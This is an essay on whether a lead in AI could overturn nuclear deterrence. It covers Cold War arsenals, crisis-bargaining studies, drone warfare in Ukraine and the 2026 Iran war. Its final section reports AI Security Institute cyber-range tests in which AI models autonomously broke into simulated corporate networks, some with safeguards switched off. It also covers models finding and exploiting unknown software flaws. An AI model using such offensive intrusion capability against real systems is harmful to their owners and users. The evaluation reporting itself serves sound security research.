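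Critics of the second arms limitation treaty with the Soviet Union disagreed, because only the land-based missiles could attack Soviet silos. A president who had lost them could still strike Soviet cities, but might not, since the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. This worry is about relative advantage, since it depends on what each side would have left after the first exchange. It also assumes that a Soviet leader would stake the country on an American president not retaliating for a nuclear attack on American soil, which seems a terrible bet. Even so, the worry significantly influenced the American decision to seek land-based missiles that could survive an attack and then hit Soviet silos.

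The political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green thinks competing made sense. According to War on the Rocks' summary of his case, leaders doubted that their arsenals would survive an attack, and they couldn't be sure that the other side believed in mutual assured destruction. A government that acted as though it didn't believe in mutual assured destruction might also gain an advantage in a crisis. That incentive would remain even if both sides' weapons were certain to survive an attack.

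### The hunt for Soviet submarines and mobile missiles

For a long time, most analysts took for granted that submarines and mobile launchers were safe because they were too hard to find. Green and Austin Long challenged this in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), a history of American efforts to find such weapons. They concluded that second-strike forces had been "far more vulnerable than most analysts are willing to credit".

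Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, reviews their evidence. At sea, the United States listened for submarines with the Sound Surveillance System, a network of microphones fixed to the seabed, and later with arrays that ships towed. The navy and the National Security Agency intercepted radio signals. The United States developed signals satellites and drones to map and follow mobile missiles on land, and kept improving these methods after the Cold War.

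The navy meant to use what it learned to put pressure on Moscow during a crisis or early in a war. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how American plans in the 1980s explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines. A Soviet leader who knew this had good reason to worry about the relative quality of the two navies, whatever the damage tables showed.

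Ross admires the research but expects sceptics to notice how often Long and Green use phrases such as "could have" and "likely". Long and Green are careful not to claim too much, and what they show falls far short of the ability to carry out a disarming strike. Tracking a submarine for weeks is impressive, but an attacker would need to know where all of them were at the same moment. If the United States had a 90 per cent chance of tracking each of ten submarines at any given time, and the chances were independent, it would have tracked all ten at once only about 35 per cent of the time.

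Timing mattered on land too. McKinzie and colleagues simulated a 30-minute American attack on Russia's nuclear forces with 1,289 warheads. It severely damaged more than 90 per cent of the missile silos and destroyed all fifty garrisons and bases for one type of mobile missile. But it hit only the submarines that were in port and the bombers that were at their bases.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made the broadest case against Jervis. They argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that nuclear stalemate is hard to achieve and, as a review from Air University puts it, "not necessarily enduring". They also point out that stalemate doesn't deter everything, since a state can be safe from nuclear attack and still face a conventional one, as E-International Relations notes in its account of the book. In their view, states kept competing because they had no guarantee of staying safe.

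Yet in an earlier article Lieber and Press accepted that the link between nuclear weapons and stalemate "was correct during the latter decades of the Cold War", the same decades in which Long and Green find American tracking most impressive. The two positions are compatible if Soviet forces were easier to find than analysts thought but still too hard to eliminate. The Soviet Union would then have been above the deterrent floor, but by a smaller margin than outsiders assumed.

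### Whether the larger arsenal wins crises

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that a rival's larger arsenal matters in a confrontation even when a state is safe from attack. In a crisis, each side runs some risk of nuclear war in the hope that the other will back down first. In simplified form, if S is the value of what a state has at stake and C is the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, the state should hold out as long as the risk of war stays below S/C. Suppose S is 1 and C is 100 for both sides, but a larger arsenal lowers the stronger side's C to 80. The stronger side can then tolerate a risk of 1.25 per cent and the weaker side only 1 per cent, so the weaker side should back down first.

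This can happen even if both sides have second-strike capability. Superiority may help if leaders think a war that kills 90 million of their people is meaningfully worse than one that kills 70 million. If they think either war would be the end of their country, C is the same for both sides and the advantage disappears.

Matthew Kroenig tested the theory on 20 crises between nuclear states from 1946 to 2001, using a standard dataset that records whether each participant achieved its goals. He split the crises into 26 pairs of opponents and counted both members of each pair, giving 52 observations. He reports in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) that the side with more warheads achieved its goals 53 per cent of the time, and the side with fewer 15 per cent.

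*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013), published in the same issue, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann looked at more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour, and found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. They think this is because nuclear weapons are no use for seizing territory, and because carrying out a nuclear threat would hurt the state that made it more than losing most disputes would.

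Part of the disagreement is over which cases to count. Sechser and Fuhrmann study only compellence, meaning threats that aim to make an opponent do something, while Kroenig includes every serious confrontation between nuclear states. Kroenig objects that compellence is hard to distinguish from deterrence. Whether the United States was deterring the Soviet Union in 1962 or compelling it depends on whether the status quo was Cuba before the missiles arrived or after. But Kroenig's broader criterion also admits some odd cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, cite the Congo in 1964, when American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages. The Soviet Union denounced the operation, and Kroenig's data record an American victory, though the United States had made no demands and the Soviet Union had made no concessions.

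How allies are counted makes an even bigger difference. The Soviet Union prevailed in the Berlin crisis of 1961 although the United States had far more warheads, which seems to count against Kroenig's theory. But the dataset also pairs the Soviet Union with Britain and with France, which both had fewer warheads than it did. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, this turns one case against the theory into four cases for it, and the effect of superiority disappears when allies' arsenals are counted together. Kroenig answers with the Suez crisis of 1956, in which Washington pressed Britain and France to withdraw. He says it would be absurd to credit them with American warheads in that crisis. Each side seems right about its own example, which suggests that no single rule for counting allies will work.

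In a separate reply, Kroenig (2013) also criticized the other dataset, objecting that some of its results made military weakness look like an asset. Sechser and Fuhrmann responded that weak states often have strong reasons to resist, such as protecting their reputations.

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reran Kroenig's analysis. The two observations from each pair of opponents aren't independent, so the analysis has to group them, but a coding error had produced 17 groups instead of 26. The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if superiority made no difference. Fixing the error raised it from 0.003 to 0.039, and a correction for small samples then raised it to 0.072, just above the usual 0.05 limit. An assured second strike did predict success, as one would expect on the threshold view, though Higgins and colleagues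 warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

Abby Fanlo and a co-author studied how much larger an arsenal had to be before it helped, and they describe the results in the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023). The stronger side does better if superiority means having even one more warhead, but the advantage disappears if it means having at least twice as many. At very large ratios, the stronger side does worse. Where one side had at least eighteen times as many weapons, the weaker side deterred it 82 per cent of the time.

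The pattern fits poorly with Kroenig's argument, which implies that a bigger advantage should help more. But it doesn't show that large arsenals are a handicap, because there are very few crises at those ratios, and a much weaker state may get into one only when it cares a great deal about the outcome. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that crises work in different ways, which would help explain why the findings depend so much on which crises a researcher includes. Around twenty cases are too few to establish statistically whether superiority helps in bargaining.

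### Kennedy's caution in Cuba

Leaders' behavior in crises is better evidence of whether a large lead made them feel safe. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy had about twenty times as many warheads as Khrushchev, yet he promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. In 1963, he warned publicly against forcing a nuclear opponent to choose between "a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war". In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue that leaders in such crises found superiority irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst.

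McNamara's estimates help explain the caution. He calculated that 100 Soviet warheads of ten megatons each would kill 88 million Americans, nearly half the population. Even a tenth of those warheads would have caused the worst disaster in American history. A modest chance of losing several cities seems to have been enough to make Kennedy cautious, whether or not he believed that the Soviet Union could meet the Pentagon's standard of assured destruction.

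The nuclear balance may still have mattered in the crisis. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and Kroenig can reasonably count that as a win for the stronger side. Khrushchev had also sent them partly because American superiority frightened him. But the United States also had overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba, so it is hard to say how much its warheads contributed to his decision to withdraw. The case is most useful as evidence about the decision to attack, because a twenty-to-one lead did not make a first strike look safe.

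### What survives of the contrast

McNamara's table supports the idea that nuclear damage has a threshold, though choosing it took judgement. Keeping enough warheads safe to inflict that damage took constant work throughout the Cold War. For example, a submarine quiet enough to avoid detection in 1965 might have been detectable by 1985.

Relative advantage therefore already mattered before AI. The more useful question is how large a lead a state needs to overcome the threshold. The United States had a huge lead in warheads in 1962 and later a large one in undersea tracking, but neither seems to have given its leaders confidence that they could escape retaliation. To show that AI leaves no deterrent floor, someone would have to show that a lead in AI could give leaders that confidence, and do it faster than the weaker state could repair its defences.

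## The argument that AI leaves no deterrent floor

The argument has four premises:

1. AI forces must defeat other AI forces to do their job.
2. Extra capability keeps paying, so no level is ever enough.
3. A state with a lead in AI can field superior forces before its rival catches up.
4. Those forces can cancel the rival's nuclear retaliation.

If only the first three are true, the state with better AI wins conventional battles but still has to fear its rival's warheads. The fourth makes this an argument about nuclear deterrence, and its truth depends on whether AI could break into command networks or find hidden launchers. The others are easier to test, because armies already use AI and some information about the size of national leads is public.

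### Aschenbrenner and other proponents

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes all four claims in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A state a couple of years ahead could then locate the quietest submarines and build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He concludes that its advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

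Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. For such a lead to match 20 to 30 years of progress at today's pace, military research would have to run about 7 to 30 times faster.

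The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) argued that technology alone can't explain the lopsided losses, since US Marines in tanks of 1960s design also lost very few people. In his account, coalition technology was devastating because Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, left troops exposed to it. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war isn't evidence for or against the fourth premise.

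Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take a more conditional view in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They write that a state with a "strategic monopoly" on superintelligence could reshape world affairs on its own terms and might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. (Cortés also had many thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox weakened the Aztecs.) But they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to such a monopoly. Lonergan cites their work as an example of technologists' hype about military AI.

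*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the wider view the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect the first state or company with sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all the others. They expect AI to take over AI research, which would make a small lead grow until nobody could close it. The leader would then use its AI to invent and mass-produce weapons.

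Garrison Moratto's essay of September 2026, published both as *Infinite Friction* and as *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, focuses on the second premise. Moratto argues that a plateau of strategic stability will come only from control "of the continuum", not from a static balance of power like the one the nuclear powers once negotiated. Someone could accept this and still think submarines will stay hidden. AI Frontiers focuses instead on whether a large AI lead could disarm a nuclear rival.

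### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Many scholars distrust comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply lessons from nuclear weapons to AI. She lists the usual objections: nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the economy, software is hard to detect, and private companies do much of the AI research. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

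Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because of the differences. Nuclear theory gives people precise language for describing them, and learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself informative. The argument against a deterrent floor uses the comparison in this way.

The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is still a problem for the argument that AI leaves no deterrent floor. Asking how much AI a country needs to deter an attack may make as little sense as asking how much electricity it needs. For example, AI could keep improving indefinitely without changing the contest between submarines and the forces hunting them, if the hunters are limited by how far sound carries in the sea.

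### Drones, jammers and Hex

The claim that AI must defeat other AI fits some contests well. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pitted AI pilots from eight teams against one another in simulated dogfights. The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nothing. All that mattered in these fights was being better than the other pilot, though the AI received its opponent's exact position, which it would not have in a real battle.

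In Ukraine, by contrast, most attack drones target soldiers and vehicles, and crude defences often stop them. A net over a road can catch a drone regardless of how good its software is. A jammer cuts the radio link between drone and operator, and a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable avoids jamming without any AI. The premise is therefore too narrow. As with missile defence, advantage can be relative even when a weapon doesn't have to fight others of its kind, but a state that is behind in AI may be able to compete by other means.

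The second premise, that extra capability keeps adding to an advantage, has some experimental support from board games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AI agents to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He varied the board size, from 3 by 3 cells to 9 by 9, and the amount of computing power used in training. At first, extra computing power made almost no difference. Over a long range after that, every tenfold increase raised an agent's rating by about 500 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. The gains stopped as the agents approached perfect play.

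A difference of D points on the Elo scale corresponds to odds of winning of 10^(D/400). If agent A has trained with a times the compute of agent B, and both are in the middle stretch, D is 500 × log₁₀(a), so A's odds of winning are a^1.25. This is Hirshleifer's ratio form with m equal to 1.25, and it gives these results:

| A's compute, as a multiple of B's | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 62% |
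| 2 | 70% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.7% |

In that stretch, only the proportional lead matters, whatever the absolute level, as the premise requires. But the weaker agent still wins three games in ten against an opponent with twice its compute. Aschenbrenner's "no contest" would require a much larger lead, or a contest in which leads are more decisive than they are in Hex.

Jones also found that each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed to reach the plateau of perfect play by about seven, so a 9 by 9 board needs roughly 120,000 times as much as a 3 by 3 one. Hard problems therefore leave room for a better system to keep winning for a very long time, and war is presumably a much harder problem than Hex. But even a perfect player can't win from every position. The first player in Hex always wins with perfect play, so a perfect player who moves second against another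 perfect player will lose.

Many wartime tasks do reach a point where more capability stops helping. Once a missile reliably lands close enough to destroy its target, more accuracy adds nothing. Software that has identified every vehicle in a satellite photograph can't do better without another photograph, and it can't identify a launcher parked inside a tunnel. If the rival hardens the target or adds decoys, better AI may become useful again. Whether extra capability keeps helping therefore depends on whether the rival can keep making the problem harder, and on whether the limit is intelligence or something else, such as sensor range.

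### How long AI leads last

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap may be wider than the public one.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Aschenbrenner had expected electricity and construction to be the main constraint on the biggest projects, which would favour China. Epoch says China has plenty of energy, and attributes the gap to Huawei making far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia.

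Better algorithms partly make up for missing chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with 7 per cent of the leader's compute could match the leader's present capability in about a year and a half without buying more chips, as long as it had access to the new methods. This would make the rival safe if security has a threshold at today's level, but would do it little good if advantage is relative, because the leader would have improved further by then.

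It is hard to keep rivals from getting AI methods. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can copy much of what matters in the Pentagon's systems without breaking into them, through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of the public models underneath those systems. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that American algorithms might soon be as useful as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but that China would steal them unless the companies greatly improved their security. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project Hatz summarizes, expected from the history of Soviet spying that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. However, spying and distillation don't supply chips or drone factories,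 and distillation doesn't work on a model that its developer keeps private.

Proponents of the dominance doctrine answer that these patterns will break down once AI does most AI research. Amadori and colleagues report the belief that from then on any gap "could only grow over time". Whether the gap grows depends on how one measures it. Suppose one state's AI has a capability of 150 and its rival's has 100, and both double every year. After three years they reach 1,200 and 800. The absolute gap has grown from 50 to 400, but the leader is still 1.5 times as capable, and the rival is still seven months behind. The leader's chance of winning is unchanged in Hirshleifer's ratio form but much higher in the difference form.

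The proportional lead would also grow only if the leader's AI improved at a faster rate than the rival's. This might happen if better AI researchers kept raising the growth rate, but it might not if good ideas became harder to find. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch to investors, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". At the end of 2026, several companies are still competing for first place, but it is too early to call the prediction wrong because it concerned later generations of models.

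### From software to fielded forces

A lead in a laboratory has no military effect until someone puts the technology into service. If the leader is L months ahead in research, takes F months to field a new system, and its rival takes R months, the leader's superiority in the field lasts

L + R − F months.

If the leader is eight months ahead in research and both sides take eighteen months to field the system, the leader has eight months of superiority. If the rival can field it in twelve months, the leader has only two months of superiority, and if the rival needs only nine, the rival fields it first.

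The political scientist Michael Horowitz has studied why the first state to invent a weapon is often not the one that benefits from it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. Britain launched the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, but the American and Japanese navies made carriers their main striking force. Many states can buy a cheap commercial technology, but if it also requires new units, training and habits of command, rich states with rigid armed forces can fall behind poorer ones. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz applied this argument to AI and concluded that a first mover would find it hard to keep its advantage if military uses stayed close to civilian ones.

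Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, shows how long military adoption can take. It began in 2017 as an effort to have software analyse drone video. NATO bought a version in March 2025 and, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), declared it fully operational in August 2026 after extensive testing. NATO therefore took about seventeen months to put existing software into full service, which is probably longer than the best open-weight models lag behind the best American ones.

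The atomic bomb also took time to become a military advantage. The United States tested it in July 1945, four years before the Soviet Union did, and no country has had a clearer lead in an important weapon. Yet the United States had only 9 bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948. By the time it had enough to fight the kind of war its planners imagined, the monopoly was nearly over.

These delays come from human institutions and factories, and Aschenbrenner expects AI to change both. Robot factories that build more robot factories would greatly shorten F, though he admits that nobody knows "the many frictions that could slow things down". A state that trusted its AI enough to skip the testing could also field it sooner, but it might fail in its first battle.

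### Ukraine's countermeasure cycle

A rival doesn't have to copy a new weapon if it can find a way to stop it, which is usually quicker. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that when Ukraine first used Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite, about 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets. Six weeks later Russian jamming had cut this to 6 per cent. Excalibur is not an AI weapon, but it had taken years to develop and was far more advanced than anything Russia fired back.

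Small attack drones have gone through several rounds of measure and countermeasure. Russia and Ukraine both began by flying them over ordinary radio links, and both learned to jam the links. Operators switched to other frequencies, and the jammers followed. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones on fibre-optic cables, which jamming can't affect, and Ukraine soon had its own. The cable adds weight and can snag, and troops responded by covering roads with nets. AI was introduced mainly as another way to counter jamming, with software that locks on to a target and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres after the signal is lost.

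*Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, concludes that militaries which adapt slowly will have "shrinking windows of superiority" as a war goes on. This is good evidence that a lead in AI does not automatically become lasting superiority, since the side with better software may need different software a few months later.

The war is less informative about a surprise attack. Russian and Ukrainian engineers learned to stop each new weapon because they saw it in action and survived to work on the problem, but a state that lost its whole nuclear force on the first night would have no chance to adapt. The attacker, however, would be relying on weapons that had never faced a real countermeasure. Excalibur's 70 per cent would have been a very poor guide to its performance six weeks later, and an attacker that overestimated p by that much would face almost the entire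 enemy arsenal.

### The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, software that Palantir now supplies, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Such software combines images and intelligence reports, suggests targets and matches them with weapons, work that once occupied large staffs. Doing this work faster is valuable to a state trying to hit many targets before they move.

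It is much harder to say how much of the result came from AI. The attackers also had stealth aircraft, precise bombs and years of intelligence on Iran, and Israeli strikes in 2024 and 2025 had already damaged Iranian air defences. A high tempo also doesn't require modern AI. On the heaviest early day of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American-led coalition flew roughly 1,700 sorties, counting some 500 cruise missiles. Isolating AI's contribution would require knowing how many of the Iranian targets human analysts would have found in time without it, and nobody has published such a comparison. Even the suppliers may not know. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in one of the war's most notorious strikes.

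That strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Whatever the inquiry finds, fast targeting depends on accurate, current information. This matters a great deal for a disarming strike, because a mobile launcher may have driven away since the last satellite pass.

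Air superiority didn't settle the war either. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed again, even with help from AI. Scharre (2026) reads the war as a sign that American dominance is fading. The United States held long leads in stealth and precision weapons, but he doesn't expect it to hold one in drones and AI, because cheap drones and widely available software let smaller states strike well behind the front. Both judgements count against the third premise, at least for the AI that armies have now. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, which neither side had.

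Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war could not test the fourth premise. It does show that a technologically superior enemy can attack a state without a deterrent floor, as was true long before AI.

### Deterrence without AI parity

Suppose that the first three premises are true anyway. A state with a secure second strike still wouldn't need to match its rival's AI, because it wouldn't be trying to win a contest between AI systems. North Korea has nothing close to a frontier model, but an American president thinking of attacking it has to consider what a few surviving warheads could do to Seoul, Tokyo or perhaps Los Angeles. Better American drones don't make any of those losses acceptable. (North Korean artillery also threatens Seoul, so the warheads aren't the only reason for caution.)

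The gap can be large even if hiding and finding are a contest between AI systems. If finding the state's 200 launchers followed the same curve as Hex, with m at 1.25, its rival would have to put in almost six times as much effort as the state to break deterrence. Nobody has shown that finding launchers follows this curve, and with a higher m a much smaller lead would be enough. But the calculation shows that "only the size of the lead counts" and "any lead is dangerous" are different claims. The weaker state can also widen its margin without better AI, by building more launchers or moving them more often.

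Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in their interview with Rodriguez, accept that a state whose AI undermined nuclear deterrence could become unrivalled in its power to "threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries", but they doubt whether AI will give any state that ability. This seems the right place to disagree, because the objection that secure forces don't need AI parity depends mainly on those forces being secure. If a rival's lead in AI can make a state's second strike insecure, the objection no longer applies to that state.

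The objection also applies to only some of what a state might want to protect. China could keep all its launchers safe and still lose a drone war over Taiwan, and would then have to decide whether to threaten nuclear war over the island.

Aschenbrenner's best reply to both the objection and the delays in fielding is hacking. He suggests that the first superintelligences, even before they were widely deployed, might be able to shut down a rival's forces. Such an attack needs no factories, so F could be very short. The attacker also doesn't have to find the launchers if the attack can stop the order to fire from reaching them.

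## What cyber evidence shows about stronger and weaker systems

In his reply, Aschenbrenner assumes that a state with better AI could break into whatever a state with worse AI is trying to protect. He would be wrong if cyber security has a threshold, a level of defence that keeps out even a much better attacker. Researchers have produced a fair amount of evidence on this since 2025, but most of it comes from simulated networks, and the best-known results involve no AI defender.

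### Why the balance is hard to measure

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend or achieve to overcome a given defensive effort. If a company spends $1 million protecting a network and an attacker can get in for $100,000, the balance seems to favour the attacker. Many people think attackers usually have this advantage in cyberspace, because a defender has to protect everything while an attacker needs only one way in. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars lean towards this view but have not reached a consensus.

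Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that the balance depends on value as well as cost. She defines it by comparing the value of an operation minus its cost for the attacker with the value of defending minus its cost for the defender. If the attacker in the example spends $100,000 to steal documents worth $50,000 to it, it loses $50,000 even though the attack was cheap.

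Slayton thinks nobody can assess the balance between offense and defense for cyberspace as a whole, because it depends on the skills and technology of particular organizations. A Belfer Center policy brief summarizing her article attributes the attacker's apparent advantage mostly to the "offense's relatively simple goals and the defense's poor management". For example, a thief who wants to copy a database has a simpler task than a company that must keep intruders out while letting ten thousand employees log in every morning.

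The historical record is also badly incomplete. The statistics omit undetected successful intrusions and most failed ones, and governments keep their best tools secret. AI makes measurement somewhat easier because researchers can run the same attack on the same network a dozen times and record what each side did and spent.

### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens to the balance when both sides invest more. The question is relevant to AI because AI lets both attackers and defenders search far more for the same money. They used contest success functions, which Hirshleifer applied to conflict, to build simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws. In both models, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call OD-scaling.

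A stripped-down example shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. The attacker finds each flaw with probability a. The defender finds each with probability d and fixes everything it finds. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability a(1 − d). The attacker's chance of having at least one way in is therefore

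1 − (1 − a(1 − d))²⁰.

If both sides search equally well, the results are:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance of a way in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

When neither side searches much for flaws, the attacker usually finds none. As both search harder, they mostly find different flaws, and the attacker accumulates ones the defender doesn't know about. With enough searching, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, and the attacker has few left to use.

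The value of a lead depends on how many flaws both sides already find. When both find 1 per cent, an attacker that improves to 10 per cent raises its chance of success from 18 to 88 per cent. When both find 99 per cent, an attacker that improves to 100 per cent gains only about a fifth of a percentage point. Advantage in the same contest is therefore relative at low levels of effort but has a threshold at high ones. Evidence that better AI attackers win today doesn't show that they will keep winning as both sides improve.

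The example generously assumes that the number of flaws is fixed, both sides search the same code, fixes take effect at once, and no fix introduces a new flaw. The number of flaws matters most. If the program had 2,000, a defender that found 99 per cent would still miss about 20, and a perfect attacker would be practically certain to get in. To be safe, the defender has to leave well under one flaw on average, which is very hard to do in a large program that gets new code every week. Attackers also get in with stolen passwords and through badly configured machines, and searching the code for flaws won't fix those problems.

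### AISI's ranges in April and December 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into on its own, planning the attack and recovering when a step fails. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for its hardest range so far.

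Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, AISI had left a weak route for models to discover. It put no deliberate weakness in Zero Energy, so a model had to find one that the designers had missed.

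| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three models are OpenAI's. GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated fault cut short. Twelve wins out of twelve is a very strong result, and AISI had expected the range to last much longer. It doesn't prove that a model always wins, since one with a true success rate of 78 per cent would win twelve in a row about one time in twenty.

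In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network with a planted route. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. When AISI ran the new tests in November, the best models won every time on a network that AISI considers significantly harder, though it can't say by how much.

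OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so a few months of progress took the success rate on this network from zero to 100 per cent, though AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. This is good evidence for the view that small leads in AI matter a lot. But the test compares two attackers facing the same fixed defence, so it shows much less about what a better defender could do.

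Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other limits that AISI acknowledged. The range had automated security controls, but no security team to monitor the network and respond. AISI also unintentionally gave the models extra access to internal systems. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside would. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search.

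OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off during the tests. This matters a great deal for judging what criminals can do with the public version, but very little for judging what a government could do with its own model.

Real products have resisted attack better than the simulated company did. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63 per cent on easy challenges, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was between 14 and 17 per cent in each of these groups. Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, which Irregular calls "Elite". GPT-6 Astra therefore still failed against some targets, even though it beat Zero Energy in every completed run, and it is not known whether the next model will fail against them too.

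AI models are improving at cyber tasks so quickly that a lag of a few months may leave a weaker system far less capable. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated eight months. AISI also found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by about four to seven months on cyber tasks, based on models up to February. At that rate of doubling, the leading closed models can complete tasks roughly two to three times as long as open-weight models can.

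### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organizations, which used it to look for flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a real test of whether defenders can use a lead in AI to move along Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve before attackers catch up.

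Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw from developing a way to exploit it. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It found the gain in discovering flaws much harder to establish.

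Defenders found many serious flaws. Across 21 large organizations, the number on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that models like Mythos Preview had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. Epoch points out, however, that spending on the search rose sharply at the same time, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending.

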